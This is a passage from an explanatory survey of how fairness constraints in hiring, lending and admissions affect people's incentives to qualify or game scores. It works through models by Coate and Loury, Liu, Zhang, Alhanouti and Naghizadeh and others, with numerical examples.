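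Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing equilibrium*. The employer believes that members of group B are less likely to be qualified and lowers its standard to compensate, which gives them less reason to qualify. Under the constraint, 56% of each group could also qualify, but that outcome is unstable. If the employer believed that 55% of group B was qualified, its belief would still fall to 44%. If the regulator then dropped the constraint, the employer would go back to rejecting group B's unclear results, so the constraint would have to be permanent.

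A patronizing equilibrium can arise when two different thresholds lead to the same acceptance rate once people have responded. Raising a threshold directly excludes some people. If the threshold is low, raising it also persuades more people to qualify, and qualified people are more likely to be accepted. Coate and Loury prove that if this second effect is ever so large that a higher threshold increases acceptances, a patronizing equilibrium exists for some stakes and employer payoffs, provided group A is large enough. If a higher threshold always reduces acceptances, equal acceptance rates must lead to equal beliefs about the two groups.

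As a rough guide, they expect the constraint to work if scores reveal little about who is qualified, or if the average worker would find training a poor investment even at the threshold that most encourages it. But equal beliefs can leave both groups worse off if employers come to think as badly of group A as they did of group B.

A patronizing equilibrium isn't necessarily bad for group B. In the example, a qualified worker's chance of getting the job rises from 70% to 100%, and an unqualified worker's from zero to 37%. Fang and Moro point out that the group can only gain in Coate and Loury's model because wages are fixed. When firms compete on pay, as in Moro and Norman's model, a worker at the threshold earns the same in either job. Equal acceptance rates lower group B's threshold, so a worker at the threshold is less likely to be qualified and earns less. Everyone from group B in the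 basic job gets the same lower wage. The direct effect gives the group more reason to qualify but makes many of its members poorer.

### The same constraints with opposite effects

The two groups in the patronizing example are identical, but equal acceptance rates can also discourage a group that has less to gain from acceptance, and so can equal error rates. In the earlier example of an employer with continuous scores, the stake is 1 in group A and 0.6 in group B. If we again assume that group A is much larger, the employer keeps group A's threshold where it would be without a constraint.

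An employer that gains as much from a right acceptance as it loses from a wrong one does best with a threshold *t* of 1 − π, where π is the group's qualified share. Workers respond to the threshold with π = stake × 2*t*(1 − *t*). Leaving aside the outcome in which nobody qualifies, these two equations give *t* = 1/(2 × stake). The threshold is therefore 0.5 for group A, where 50% qualify, and 0.83 for group B, where 17% qualify.

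Both groups have the same score distributions, so equal error rates require using group A's threshold of 0.5 for group B. At that threshold, 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of group B qualifies.

For equal acceptance rates, note that the employer accepts a share FPR + π × (TPR − FPR) of a group. In group A this is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. Group B's threshold must therefore satisfy

(1 − *t*)² + 1.2*t*(1 − *t*) × 2*t*(1 − *t*) = 0.5,

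which gives *t* = 0.40 and a qualified share of 29%.

Now suppose that a right acceptance gains four times as much as a wrong one loses. The employer can afford more mistakes, and its best threshold becomes (1 − π)/(1 + 3π). Combining this with the workers' response gives

(1 + 3π)² = 8 × stake × (1 − π).

In the solution, the share who qualify (π) is 40% in group A and 28% in group B, and the thresholds (*t*) are 0.27 and 0.39. Requiring equal error rates lowers group B's threshold to 0.27, which reduces the share who qualify to 0.6 × 0.40 = 24%. The employer accepts 69% of group A, and accepting the same share of group B requires lowering its threshold to 0.21, at which only 20% qualify.

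| Employer's gain compared with its loss | Constraint | Group B's threshold | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | Qualified share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 0.83 | 31% | 3% | 0.28 | 17% |
| Equal | Equal error rates | 0.50 | 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 30% |
| Equal | Equal acceptance rates | 0.40 | 84% | 36% | 0.48 | 29% |
| Four times | None | 0.39 | 85% | 38% | 0.47 | 28% |
| Four times | Equal error rates | 0.27 | 92% | 53% | 0.40 | 24% |
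| Four times | Equal acceptance rates | 0.21 | 95% | 62% | 0.34 | 20% |

Both constraints lower group B's threshold in both cases. The effects differ because the incentive peaks at a threshold of 0.5. The cautious employer starts at 0.83, where it turns away most qualified people, so a lower threshold mainly helps those who qualify. The employer with more to gain starts at 0.39, already below the peak, so lowering the threshold helps unqualified people more than qualified ones.

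In principle, a regulator could tell which side of the peak a threshold is on. Below the peak, scores at the threshold are more common among unqualified people than among qualified people, so borderline workers are less likely to be qualified than the group as a whole. In the second case, 20% of group B's borderline workers are qualified, compared with 28% of the whole group, so lowering the threshold would backfire. In the first case, the figures are 50% and 17%, so lowering it would help. But the regulator would need to know how many people in the whole group are qualified, including those whom employers reject.

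Coate and Loury prove a similar result for groups with different costs. A stake of 0.6 has the same effect on who qualifies as a stake of 1 with costs two-thirds higher, so their result applies here. If both thresholds are below the peak, a small step towards equal acceptance rates widens the gap in qualified shares, because group A's threshold rises towards the peak while group B's falls further below it. If both are above the peak, the gap narrows. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that when people can also game the score, a fairness constraint can likewise weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive and strengthen the other group's.

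### A comparison using survey data

Komiyama and Shimao compare four policies: no constraint, a single threshold for everyone, equal acceptance rates, and equal error rates. Coate and Loury expected a single threshold to give both groups the same incentive, which depends on scores meaning the same thing in both. In Komiyama and Shimao's example, everyone in a small group scores ten points higher than similar people in the large group. A threshold that suits the large group then admits nearly everyone in the small one, qualified or not, so few people there have a reason to qualify.

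They prove that, of the four policies, only equal error rates always give both groups the same qualified share. This follows from the investment rule because people in both groups have the same stake and the same range of costs in their model. If the stakes differed, equal error rates would leave a gap, like the one between 50% and 30% in the running example.

To see how large the effects might be, Komiyama and Shimao trained a classifier on an American survey of 2,028 white and 782 black young people. People counted as qualified if their school grade average was at least 3.0, and the classifier predicted this from other information about their school records, attitudes and location. They then calculated how an imaginary employer and its applicants would respond to each policy, using income differences in the survey to set the payoffs. Where a policy allowed several outcomes, they reported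 the best one.

| Policy | Gap in qualified share | Employer's gain per applicant | Total gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 9.8 points | $1,614 | $2,339 |
| Single threshold | 8.8 points | $1,597 | $2,305 |
| Equal acceptance rates | 12.8 points | $1,565 | $2,411 |
| Equal error rates | 0 points | $1,004 | $1,412 |

Requiring equal error rates removed the gap but cut the total gain by 40%. The classifier judged white applicants more accurately, so the employer had to make its decisions about them less accurate to match. Jung and colleagues found the same problem with noisier scores, and it suggests that better information about black applicants would help a lot.

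Requiring equal acceptance rates widened the gap but slightly raised the total. Komiyama and Shimao explain that the employer's threshold for white applicants had been below the level at which the incentive to qualify is strongest, so raising it gave more of them a reason to qualify. When the other group is small, this gain can exceed the loss from accepting more unqualified people from that group.

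These figures depend on the model. The survey supplied the scores, but nobody in it responded to any of the policies, and the range of costs was an assumption. The result that generalises most easily is that equal treatment by the classifier need not produce equal behaviour. In a later paper, *Strategic best-response fairness framework for fair machine learning*, Shimao, Khern-Am-Nuai and colleagues (2025) argue that differences in behaviour can persist after a constraint has removed the differences in predictions.

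### Changing the stakes

With fixed stakes, equal error rates conflicted with predictive parity because they left different shares of groups A and B qualified. In their 2026 paper, Penn and Patty show that an institution can satisfy both criteria if it can change the stakes. It first equalises TPR and FPR across the groups, adding randomness to its decisions if necessary. It then adjusts each group's stake until the same share of each group qualifies. When these three rates are equal across the groups, the share of accepted people who are qualified must be equal too. Penn and Patty prove that this is possible for any two groups, however much their costs and the noise in their scores differ, without making anyone less inclined to qualify than they would be with no reward.

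In one of their examples, the costs of qualifying in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 in the first group, written N(0,1), and 1 in the second, written N(1,1). People with negative costs would qualify without any reward. Let TPR − FPR be 0.5 in both groups, and let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The qualified shares are then

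first group: Φ(0.5 × stake₁),

second group: Φ(0.5 × stake₂ − 1).

The two groups qualify at the same rate when 0.5 × stake₂ − 1 = 0.5 × stake₁, so the second group's stake must be higher by 2. For example, with a stake of 1 in both groups, 69% of the first group and 31% of the second qualify. Increasing the second group's stake to 3 raises its rate to 69% too. If TPR is 75% and FPR is 25%, this increases the qualified share of the people accepted from the second group from 57% to 87%, the same as in the first.

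In the running example, groups A and B have the same costs, so raising group B's stake from 0.6 to 1 would equalise both the stakes and the qualified shares. In Penn and Patty's example, the costs differ, so the stakes have to differ to compensate.

Equalizing qualification rates requires unequal stakes if one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution. Otherwise, a single stake can sometimes equalize them. If the first group's costs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second group's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, then 84% of each group has a cost below 2. A stake of 4 for everyone would lead exactly those people to qualify.

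But if the second group's mean is −1 instead, the qualified shares match only at a cost of −2, so the common stake would have to be −4. People would then be better off rejected than accepted. This would equalize the groups by discouraging people in both from qualifying. Without any reward, 50% of the first group and 84% of the second would qualify, but with this stake only 16% of each would.

The main objection to unequal stakes is that identical decisions then have unequal consequences. In the example with stakes of 1 and 3, two people could both qualify and be accepted, yet one would get three times as much as the other because they belong to different groups. A lender might have to offer one of them a much lower interest rate. Equal error rates appeal to people because they treat those who behave alike in the same way, and unequal stakes remove part of that equal treatment.

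Penn and Patty raise this objection themselves and don't claim that unequal stakes are the right answer. They point out that governments already attach different consequences to the same decision, through means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. But those policies depend on a person's own income, while the stakes in the model depend on the person's group. Someone in the second group who could qualify easily would therefore get a larger reward than someone in the first group who found it very hard.

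An institution can also raise the stake by making rejection worse. In Jung and colleagues' courtroom model, the stake is the penalty for a conviction, so strengthening the incentive for the group with fewer lawful job opportunities would mean longer sentences for its members.

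## Where qualification rates settle over repeated rounds

A constraint that raises a group's qualified share in one round may not keep it there, because the employer will use the new share to set its next threshold, and the next workers will respond to that threshold. Suppose the employer always picks the best threshold for the share it saw last round, so that both sides are myopic. Unlike the lenders in the 2017 paper, the employer already knows what each score means, so being myopic doesn't stop it from learning.

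### Stable and unstable shares

In the running example, an employer with equal gains and losses sets a threshold of 1 − *x* when a share *x* of the group was qualified last round. Costs run evenly from 0 to 1, so the new qualified share equals the incentive:

next share = stake × 2*x*(1 − *x*).

Group A has a stake of 1. If its qualification rate starts at 10%, it rises to 18%, 30%, 42%, 49% and 50%, where it stays. Group B has a stake of 0.6, so its next rate is 1.2*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is its current rate. If it starts at 50%, it falls to 30%, 25% and 23%, and keeps falling towards 17%.

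A share that stays the same from one round to the next is an *equilibrium*, or what Coate and Loury call a self-confirming share. An equilibrium is *stable* if the share returns to it after a small disturbance and *unstable* if the share moves further away. For group A, 50% is stable. Zero is unstable, because if 1% of the group qualifies, 2% will qualify in the next round and 4% in the one after.

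When the next share is a smooth function of the current one, an equilibrium is stable if the function's slope there is between −1 and 1, because each round multiplies a small deviation by the slope. Group B's slope at 17% is 0.8, so each round removes only a fifth of the remaining distance, which is why the group takes so long to settle.

A slope below −1 means that each correction overshoots. If group A's stake rises to 1.6, there is an equilibrium at 69%, but the slope there is −1.2. When many workers are qualified, the employer becomes lenient and fewer workers qualify. The employer then becomes strict and more workers qualify. The qualified share ends up alternating between 51% and 80%. The 87% equilibrium that a doubled stake made possible for a more cautious employer is also unstable, so repeated rounds would not settle there.

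Liu and colleagues find cycles with a different cause. In one of their models, a decision-maker must use the same rule for two groups and loses more from a wrong acceptance than it gains from a right one. Each round it switches to the rule that suits the group with fewer qualified people. That group then becomes the one with more qualified people, and the decision-maker switches back.

Stability also determines whether the gains from temporary help last. Suppose a regulator requires equal error rates for a few years, which raises group B's qualified share from 17% to 30%. Once the regulator drops the requirement, the share drifts back to 17%, because group B has no other stable equilibrium.

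The trapped group in the earlier example, where people's costs were 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8, has stable equilibria at qualification rates of 0, 20% and 50%. Any rate between 5% and 28% leads to 20% in the next round, and any rate between 28% and 72% leads to 50%. The group is trapped at 20%, where the threshold is 0.8 and the incentive is 0.32. A payment of 0.08 is therefore just enough to persuade the people with a cost of 0.4 to qualify. Half the group then qualifies, the employer lowers its threshold to 0.5, and the payments can stop after one round. A payment of 0.05 would have no effect, however long it continued.

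### When acceptance itself changes people

In Zhang and colleagues' model, each person's chance of being qualified next round depends on their group, whether they are qualified now and whether the decision-maker accepts them. Zhang and colleagues call it a "leg-up" effect when acceptance raises this chance and "lack of motivation" when acceptance lowers it. Their model leaves out the comparison of costs and rewards.

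Here are invented chances of being qualified next round for each case.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-up: qualified now | 80% | 60% |
| Leg-up: unqualified now | 40% | 20% |
| Lack of motivation: qualified now | 60% | 80% |
| Lack of motivation: unqualified now | 20% | 40% |

With the running example's scores, a threshold of 0.5 accepts 75% of qualified people and 25% of unqualified people. In the leg-up case, a qualified person has a 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75% chance of staying qualified, and an unqualified person has a 25% chance of becoming qualified. The qualified share settles at 50% in both this case and the lack-of-motivation case. If the decision-maker lowers the threshold to 0.4, the share rises to 54% in the leg-up case and falls to 47% in the lack-of-motivation case.

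In Coate and Loury's model, lowering the threshold could help or harm, depending on which side of the peak it started from. Here, lowering it has an effect in the same direction at every threshold, because people respond to being accepted rather than to how much qualifying changes their chances of acceptance.

Zhang and colleagues' main result applies when scores mean the same thing in both groups, but one group ends up less qualified because its members respond differently to decisions. In that case, equal acceptance rates and equal opportunity both make the decision-maker more lenient towards that group and stricter towards the other. This narrows the long-run gap if the leg-up effect dominates and widens it if lack of motivation dominates, but the less qualified group stays behind in both cases.

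Zhang and colleagues give examples with randomly drawn transition probabilities. In one leg-up example, the gap between the groups' qualification rates settled at 61 percentage points without a constraint, 49 with equal opportunity and 36 with equal acceptance rates. In one lack-of-motivation example, the corresponding gaps were 18, 21 and 28 points.

The effect of a fairness constraint also depends on how the groups' scores differ. Suppose both groups respond to decisions in the same way and acceptance makes people more likely to be qualified later, but unqualified people in group B score lower than unqualified people in group A. Fewer of them get loans by mistake, so fewer benefit from acceptance, and group B's qualification rate falls behind. Zhang and colleagues prove that equal opportunity then narrows the gap, provided the decision-maker gains enough from correct acceptances. Requiring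 equal acceptance rates may narrow the gap or overcorrect and leave group A behind. If the groups would have reached equal qualification rates without a constraint, despite their different scores, either constraint creates a gap.

These results apply when there is only one equilibrium, which is the case when decisions have little effect on later qualification. They also depend on transition chances that nobody has measured. Zhang and colleagues simulated lending with score distributions fitted to American credit data, in which 34% of black borrowers and 76% of white borrowers could repay at the start. They chose the transition chances themselves, trying values from 10% to 90% for rejected people who could repay and for accepted people who couldn't. When both groups had the same chances and being accepted made people more likely to be able to repay later, equal acceptance rates generally led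 to nearly equal repayment rates. Requiring equal opportunity sometimes widened the gap in repayment rates.

A similar simulation on the COMPAS data about reoffending also used assumed transitions. Under the lack-of-motivation condition, reoffending rates kept oscillating in 29% of the cases tested. A lower threshold raised this share to 36%, and a higher one reduced it to 12%. There was no oscillation when the leg-up effect dominated.

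In this model, thresholds can move a group's long-run qualification rate only within a limited range. With the leg-up chances in the table, the rate settles at 33% if the decision-maker rejects everyone and at 67% if it accepts everyone. If the other group's range were 10% to 25%, no pair of thresholds could make the two groups' rates equal. Equalizing them would require changing the transitions, for example by training borrowers after they get a loan. Zhang and colleagues prove that raising any of a group's four transition chances raises its long-run qualification rate.

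A regulator might also fine unequal acceptance rates instead of forbidding them. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (Montaseri and Gohari, 2024) shows that the effect depends on how the fine grows with the gap in acceptance rates. Suppose group B is half the population and the decision-maker would lose 0.1 by accepting the least bad group B applicant it currently rejects. Closing the gap by one percentage point means accepting another 0.5% of the population, at a loss of 0.05 per unit of gap. If the decision-maker would lose more by rejecting good group A applicants, a fine proportional to the gap has no effect below 0.05 per unit and starts to narrow the gap above that. A large enough proportional fine makes the acceptance rates equal.

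A fine proportional to the square of the gap never closes the gap completely, because closing the last bit saves almost nothing. The fine also becomes weaker as the gap shrinks. With the same costs, the multiplier on the squared gap must exceed 0.06 to affect a gap of 40 points, but 0.25 to affect a gap of 10 points. A fine that once worked may therefore stop working as people's qualifications change.

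Montaseri and Gohari then let qualifications respond to each round's decisions, in the same way for both groups. They find cases in which the fine prevents the groups from becoming equally qualified, as they would have without it. They also give conditions that rule this out. They tested their results on real data about law school applicants, but invented how the applicants' qualifications change.

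### Separate thresholds or cheaper qualification

When a test treats groups differently, a decision-maker could use a separate rule for each group, or someone could pay part of the cost of qualifying. Liu and colleagues compare these two options using the investment rule from the running example.

Suppose a score of 0.5 perfectly separates the qualified from the unqualified in group A, but the dividing score in group B is 0.7. Scores are evenly spread on each side of the dividing score, the groups are equally large, and the stake is 0.5. With a separate threshold for each group, the employer makes no mistakes, and 50% of each group qualifies.

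An employer that uses a single threshold for both groups will misclassify some people. At a threshold of 0.5, half of group A qualifies but only 36% of group B, because the employer accepts some unqualified people from group B. At 0.7, half of group B qualifies but only 30% of group A, because the employer rejects many qualified people from group A. Both outcomes are stable, and the starting share of qualified people in each group determines which one occurs. A threshold of about 0.58 would lead 42% of each group to qualify, but this equilibrium is unstable, and a small error in measuring either group's share would move the employer towards one of the stable outcomes.

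Separate rules are clearly better here, and Liu and colleagues prove that they always are when a perfect rule exists for each group. With noisy scores, separate rules can do harm because a group with its own threshold can get stuck in a trap. In the earlier trap, 50% of group A and 20% of group B were qualified. If the groups are equally large and the employer has to use one threshold for both, it sees that 35% of all workers are qualified and sets the threshold at 0.65. The incentive is then 0.455, which is enough for everyone with a cost of 0.4, so half of group B qualifies in the next round.

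A single threshold can also lower the better-off group's qualification rate. If group A made up a tenth of the workers, the overall share of qualified workers would be 23%, the incentive would be 0.35, and both groups would end up at 20%. The single threshold raises group B's rate only if group A is at least about a quarter of the population.

Liu and colleagues looked for such effects in a simulation based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They fitted the score distributions to the data but assumed the costs of becoming able to repay. When costs were spread evenly, separate rules raised the long-run qualified share of white and Asian applicants and lowered that of black and Hispanic applicants, though by less than three percentage points. When costs were concentrated around two values, separate rules made a large difference to some groups, depending on where they started. Liu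 and colleagues chose those costs to produce several stable equilibria, so the result shows that the problem can occur with realistic scores, but not that it is common.

Subsidies are more dependable. Liu and colleagues prove that if a subsidy lowers the cost of qualifying throughout a group, each equilibrium with a qualified share above zero has a counterpart under the subsidy with a higher share. In the running example, a subsidy covering 40% of each person's cost in group B would make up for the group's lower stake and raise its stable qualified share from 17% to 50%. The subsidy would have to be permanent, like the requirement of equal error rates.

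However, the new equilibrium may not be stable. In the credit simulation, reducing the average cost for black applicants generally raised their qualified share under both shared and separate rules. But under separate rules, when their average cost fell from 0.6, the other groups' level, to 0.3, their qualified share began to cycle and was lower on average than with a smaller subsidy. Under a shared rule, large subsidies for one group could also lower the other groups' qualified shares, because the decision-maker adjusted the rule to suit the subsidised group.

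### Constraints at the point of entry

Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, propose a constraint that should eventually become unnecessary. Workers in their model start in temporary jobs and later move to permanent ones. Firms have to hire the same share of each group into skilled temporary jobs, but they can hire anyone with a good enough record into permanent jobs.

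A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done good work. The two groups have the same range of ability, but education costs more for members of the group with the worse reputation. To hire equal shares of both groups, firms have to accept less education from that group, and this gets them equally able people from both. As those workers do well, their group's reputation improves, which makes education cheaper for the next generation. Firms can then require more education from that generation and still hire the same share. Hu and Chen prove that this process has one stable equilibrium, where the groups have equal reputations and firms would hire equal shares of them even if they didn't have to.

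They also compare this outcome with two kinds of unconstrained hiring, one that ignores group membership and one that uses beliefs about the groups. If firms want more skilled workers than they can find, so that the wage stays at its maximum, the constraint makes some workers better off and none worse off. Ignoring group membership doesn't solve the problem in this model, because a single standard keeps out able people whose education costs more.

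Lower standards led to a patronizing equilibrium in Coate and Loury's model because people who had not invested could get in on a noisy score. In Hu and Chen's model, firms can see how much each worker has invested and never hire anyone who invests nothing. They are unsure only whether the investment worked. Hu and Chen's result also relies on the link between a group's reputation and the cost of education. They cite research supporting this link, but their findings are theorems, and they don't estimate its strength or how many generations the process would take.

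Their permanent employers ignore group membership too, and judge workers by a record that becomes more reliable with every job. Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018), in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, study a later employer that has less information and uses all of it, including group membership. A college admits students using a noisy exam. An employer then sees their noisy grades and their group, and knows the college's admission rule. Each student's ability is fixed, so nobody can respond by becoming qualified.

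Suppose ability follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with an average of 0 in group A and −1 in group B. The exam adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the college gives no grades. If the college admits everyone from either group who scores above 0, the average ability of its students is 0.56 in group A and −0.08 in group B. An employer that needs an average ability of at least 0.3 to cover its costs will hire every graduate from group A and none from group B.

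If the college raises the bar to 2, the averages become 1.32 and 0.75, so the employer hires everyone. The employer then has no reason to consider group membership, and two equally able people have the same chance of a job regardless of group. Kannan, Roth and Ziani prove that a college can always achieve both goals by withholding grades and being selective enough. But in this example, the higher bar cuts admissions from 50% to 8% of group A and from 24% to 2% of group B. The researchers acknowledge that both goals can be met even when few people from either group get jobs.

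If the college does report informative grades, it can still make one employer ignore group membership by setting different admission thresholds for the two groups, provided it knows exactly how good a graduate must be for that employer to hire them. Kannan, Roth and Ziani prove that this becomes impossible when employers' requirements cover a range. Every employer in the range would ignore group membership only if admitted students had the same distribution of ability in both groups. Admission thresholds can't achieve that, because they let in nearly everyone of very high ability and so preserve the original difference between the groups at the top. When requirements cover a range, the college also can't give equally able people equal chances unless it admits nobody.

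Colleges could do better if their teaching improved students' abilities, which the model holds fixed. Kannan, Roth and Ziani also expect affirmative action to affect how much people invest before college, but slowly, because a new generation has to notice the opportunities and prepare for them.

### Decision-makers who look ahead

Nearly all the decision-makers so far have chosen the best rule for the present round. To see what they lose by this, suppose a large employer is the only one hiring from group B in the running example, so its own threshold determines how many people train. If it re-optimises every round, it ends up with a threshold of 0.83, a qualified share of 17% and an average gain of 0.028 per applicant.

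Now suppose the employer commits to a fixed threshold *t*. Its long-run gain per applicant is (1 − *t*)²(2.4*t* − 1), which is highest at a threshold of 0.61. At that threshold, the qualified share rises to 29% and the gain to 0.071, about two and a half times what the myopic employer earns. If workers need a round to respond, the employer loses 0.022 per applicant in the first round, but its total gain exceeds the myopic employer's by the third. The gap with group A narrows from 33 percentage points to 21 without a regulator.

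This employer knows how workers will respond. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023) ask whether a decision-maker can learn how people respond while making real decisions. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. The program tries to minimize total loss over many rounds while keeping total unfairness below a limit. Unfairness can mean a gap between groups in acceptance rates, error rates or the share of people who are qualified. A myopic decision-maker can't take the gap in qualification into account, because its current decision affects that gap only in later rounds.

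One of the two algorithms has a guarantee that, with high probability, its total extra loss compared with the best policy and its total excess unfairness each grow no faster than the square root of the number of training episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the average per episode is therefore a tenth as large. The guarantee assumes that rewards and changes in the population are linear functions of a known set of features. The other algorithm has no guarantee. It gives fairness more weight as an episode goes on, so that it can allow some unfairness early on.

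Yin and colleagues tested both on two simulated populations. The first used features fitted to the Adult dataset, a standard set of American census records, with 16 starting points and 150 rounds per episode. The second was artificial and ran for 100 rounds. In both simulations, they assumed that a behaviour spreads within a group when it benefits people more than the alternative. The myopic programs left the groups with unequal qualified shares in the census-based simulation. The learning algorithms received lower rewards at first, but they steered both groups towards high qualified shares and did better in the long run.

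The size of this advantage partly reflects the task. In the main comparisons, the programs received a reward for accepting qualified people and no penalty for accepting unqualified ones. A myopic program then does best by being lenient, which leaves people little reason to qualify. A lender that loses money on defaults would be more careful. Testing also raises an ethical problem, which Yin and colleagues recognise. Nobody can fully test such a program without using it on real people, who would be harmed by its early mistakes.

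Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, calculate the *price of fairness*, which is the fraction of the best possible profit that a fair policy loses in the worst case. A policy counts as fair if it keeps the difference between the groups' average scores below some limit. In this model, people don't choose whether to invest. A borrower's score goes up if they repay a loan and down if they default, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same.

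The price can be close to 100% over a single round, even when the two groups have almost identical scores, but close to zero over many rounds. Some applicants are *investment candidates*, whom the lender expects to lose money on now but whose scores it expects to rise. If the lender keeps accepting them, most eventually reach the maximum score and become as profitable as anyone else. The early losses are finite, so they matter less as the number of rounds grows.

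The assumptions behind this result are demanding. In the version where scores change after every loan, the chance that an acceptable applicant defaults must be far smaller than group A's initial advantage divided by the maximum score. If the advantage is 10 points out of 100, that chance must be far below 10%, perhaps 1%. But a lender expects to lose money on someone with a 1% chance of default only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. With a more ordinary ratio, there would be no investment candidates.

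Jabbari and Wang relax this by letting the lender make several loans to each person before it updates their score. They also simulated a million people over 100 rounds, in two groups with average starting scores of 90 and 70, and assumed that the chance of success rises in proportion to the score. A lender that accepted everyone whose score it expected to rise had a smaller gap and more profit than a myopic lender. It also did better than two lenders that had to limit the gap in every round.

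The parameters listed for this simulation contradict one of the paper's assumptions. The lender loses 2 and the borrower's score falls by 14 points for each default, while both gain 2 for each success. With those numbers, a lender would profit from people with scores between 50 and 87.5 while their scores fell, which the theory rules out. This may be a misprint, since swapping the two losses would make the same people investment candidates.

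The theorems also leave out the people with the lowest scores. A lender never accepts applicants if it expects both to lose money on them and to lower their scores, so their scores never change. The price of fairness is low only if the fairness limit is loose enough to allow any gap these people create.

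## Gaming, real improvement and how far ahead scored people look

In Jabbari and Wang's model, a borrower's score rises only when they repay a loan. Real applicants can also game a score, which the investment rule leaves out. Some of the lender's first-round applicants gamed theirs by opening extra credit cards.

### Doing nothing, gaming or improving

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, by Sura Alhanouti and Parinaz Naghizadeh, gives each person three options: do nothing, game the score, or improve. Gaming is cheaper. Improving tends to raise the score by more, and it makes an unqualified person qualified. The size of the rise is partly luck in both cases. A person who knows the threshold picks the option with the highest value of

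stake × (increase in the chance of acceptance) − cost.

Suppose the stake is 1. Gaming costs 0.2 and adds between 0 and 0.4 to a score, with every amount equally likely. Improving costs 0.5 and adds between 0.4 and 0.8. An unqualified person with a score of 0.5 then faces these choices:

| | Cost | Chance of acceptance at a threshold of 0.7 | Net gain | Chance of acceptance at a threshold of 0.6 | Net gain |
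|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Game | 0.2 | 50% | 0.30 | 75% | 0.55 |
| Improve | 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.7, this person improves. If the decision-maker lowers the threshold to 0.6, gaming works often enough to be the better choice, and the person stays unqualified.

More generally, people up to 0.12 below the threshold game the classifier, people between 0.12 and 0.6 below it improve, and people further away do nothing. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that this pattern holds whenever improving takes fairly little effort. If it takes moderate effort, some people below the improvers also game the classifier, because improving is now too much work for a small chance of reaching the threshold. If improving takes a great deal of effort, nobody does it.

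A lower threshold also brings improvement within reach of people with lower scores, so its overall effect depends on how many people have each score. If unqualified people have the same scores as in the running example, low scores are the most common among them.

| Threshold | Accepted without doing anything | Game | Improve | Too far away to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 36% | 16% | 48% | 0% |
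| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 62% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 11% | 73% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 9% | 9% | 63% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 6% | 54% | 36% |

The share of people who improve peaks at a threshold of 0.6, much as the incentive to qualify peaked at 0.5 when nobody could game. The share who game falls steadily as the threshold rises.

### When a lower threshold discourages improvement

A constraint such as equal acceptance rates or equal opportunity usually lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold and raises the other group's. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that if both thresholds are in the range where a higher threshold produces more improvement, the constraint reduces improvement in the disadvantaged group and increases it in the advantaged one. Gaming by unqualified people changes in the opposite direction. In the table, lowering a group's threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 cuts the share who improve from 73% to 62%.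 This can happen even when the two groups have the same costs and opportunities today, as long as one starts with lower scores or fewer qualified people.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh show that, without a fairness constraint and under fairly restrictive assumptions about scores, a decision-maker that anticipates these responses sets a higher threshold than one that treats scores as fixed. More people then improve and fewer unqualified people game. But more qualified people game too, because some who would have passed the lower threshold fall just short of the higher one. The decision-maker wants to accept these people anyway, so their gaming doesn't hurt it, but they bear the burden.

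In theory, the problem remains even if the decision-maker anticipates people's responses, because the result about fairness constraints covers that case too. A simulation using the credit scores of black and white Americans, with black borrowers as the disadvantaged group, gave a more hopeful result. When the simulated lender ignored people's responses, both constraints left fewer black borrowers able to repay than no constraint did. When it anticipated them, it largely preserved the incentive to improve. Some black borrowers would become able to repay and pass the threshold on their own, so the lender could equalise acceptance rates with a much smaller cut in the threshold for black borrowers. The lender that ignored responses also missed its fairness target, because it had equalised the groups using scores from before anyone reacted.

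The simulation probably overstates how much improving raises a borrower's score. According to its sources, steps such as paying on time or taking out a credit-builder loan add 45 to 85 points to a credit score. Credit scores usually run from 300 to 850, so 85 points is about 15% of the range. In the simulation, improving adds 0.45 to 0.85 to an unqualified borrower's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation overstates the effect of gaming in the same way. With more realistic numbers, many of the borrowers who improved would have been too far from the threshold to try.

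### When a higher threshold makes a fair rule less fair

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, study people who can game the classifier but can't improve. The decision-maker has to use one threshold for everyone, since the law often forbids basing decisions on group membership. An ordinary classifier uses the most accurate threshold, while a fair one gives up some accuracy to narrow the gap between groups in acceptance rates, TPR or FPR.

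If everyone can add 0.3 to their score, a threshold of 0.8 accepts everyone whose honest score is at least 0.5, so gaming has the same effect as lowering the threshold. To see how this affects fairness, suppose group A's scores have density 2*s* and group B's have density 2 − 2*s*. The gap in acceptance rates at a threshold *t* is 2*t*(1 − *t*). This is the same formula as the incentive to qualify in the running example, so the gap is also largest at 0.5.

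If the ordinary threshold is 0.6, the gap is 48 percentage points. The decision-maker could reduce it to 32 points by raising the threshold to 0.8 or lowering it to 0.2.

| Amount everyone can add to their score | Gap at the ordinary threshold (0.6) | Gap at the strict fair threshold (0.8) | Gap at the lenient fair threshold (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 points | 32 points | 32 points |
| 0.1 | 50 points | 42 points | 18 points |
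| 0.3 | 42 points | 50 points | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 18 points | 42 points | 0 points |

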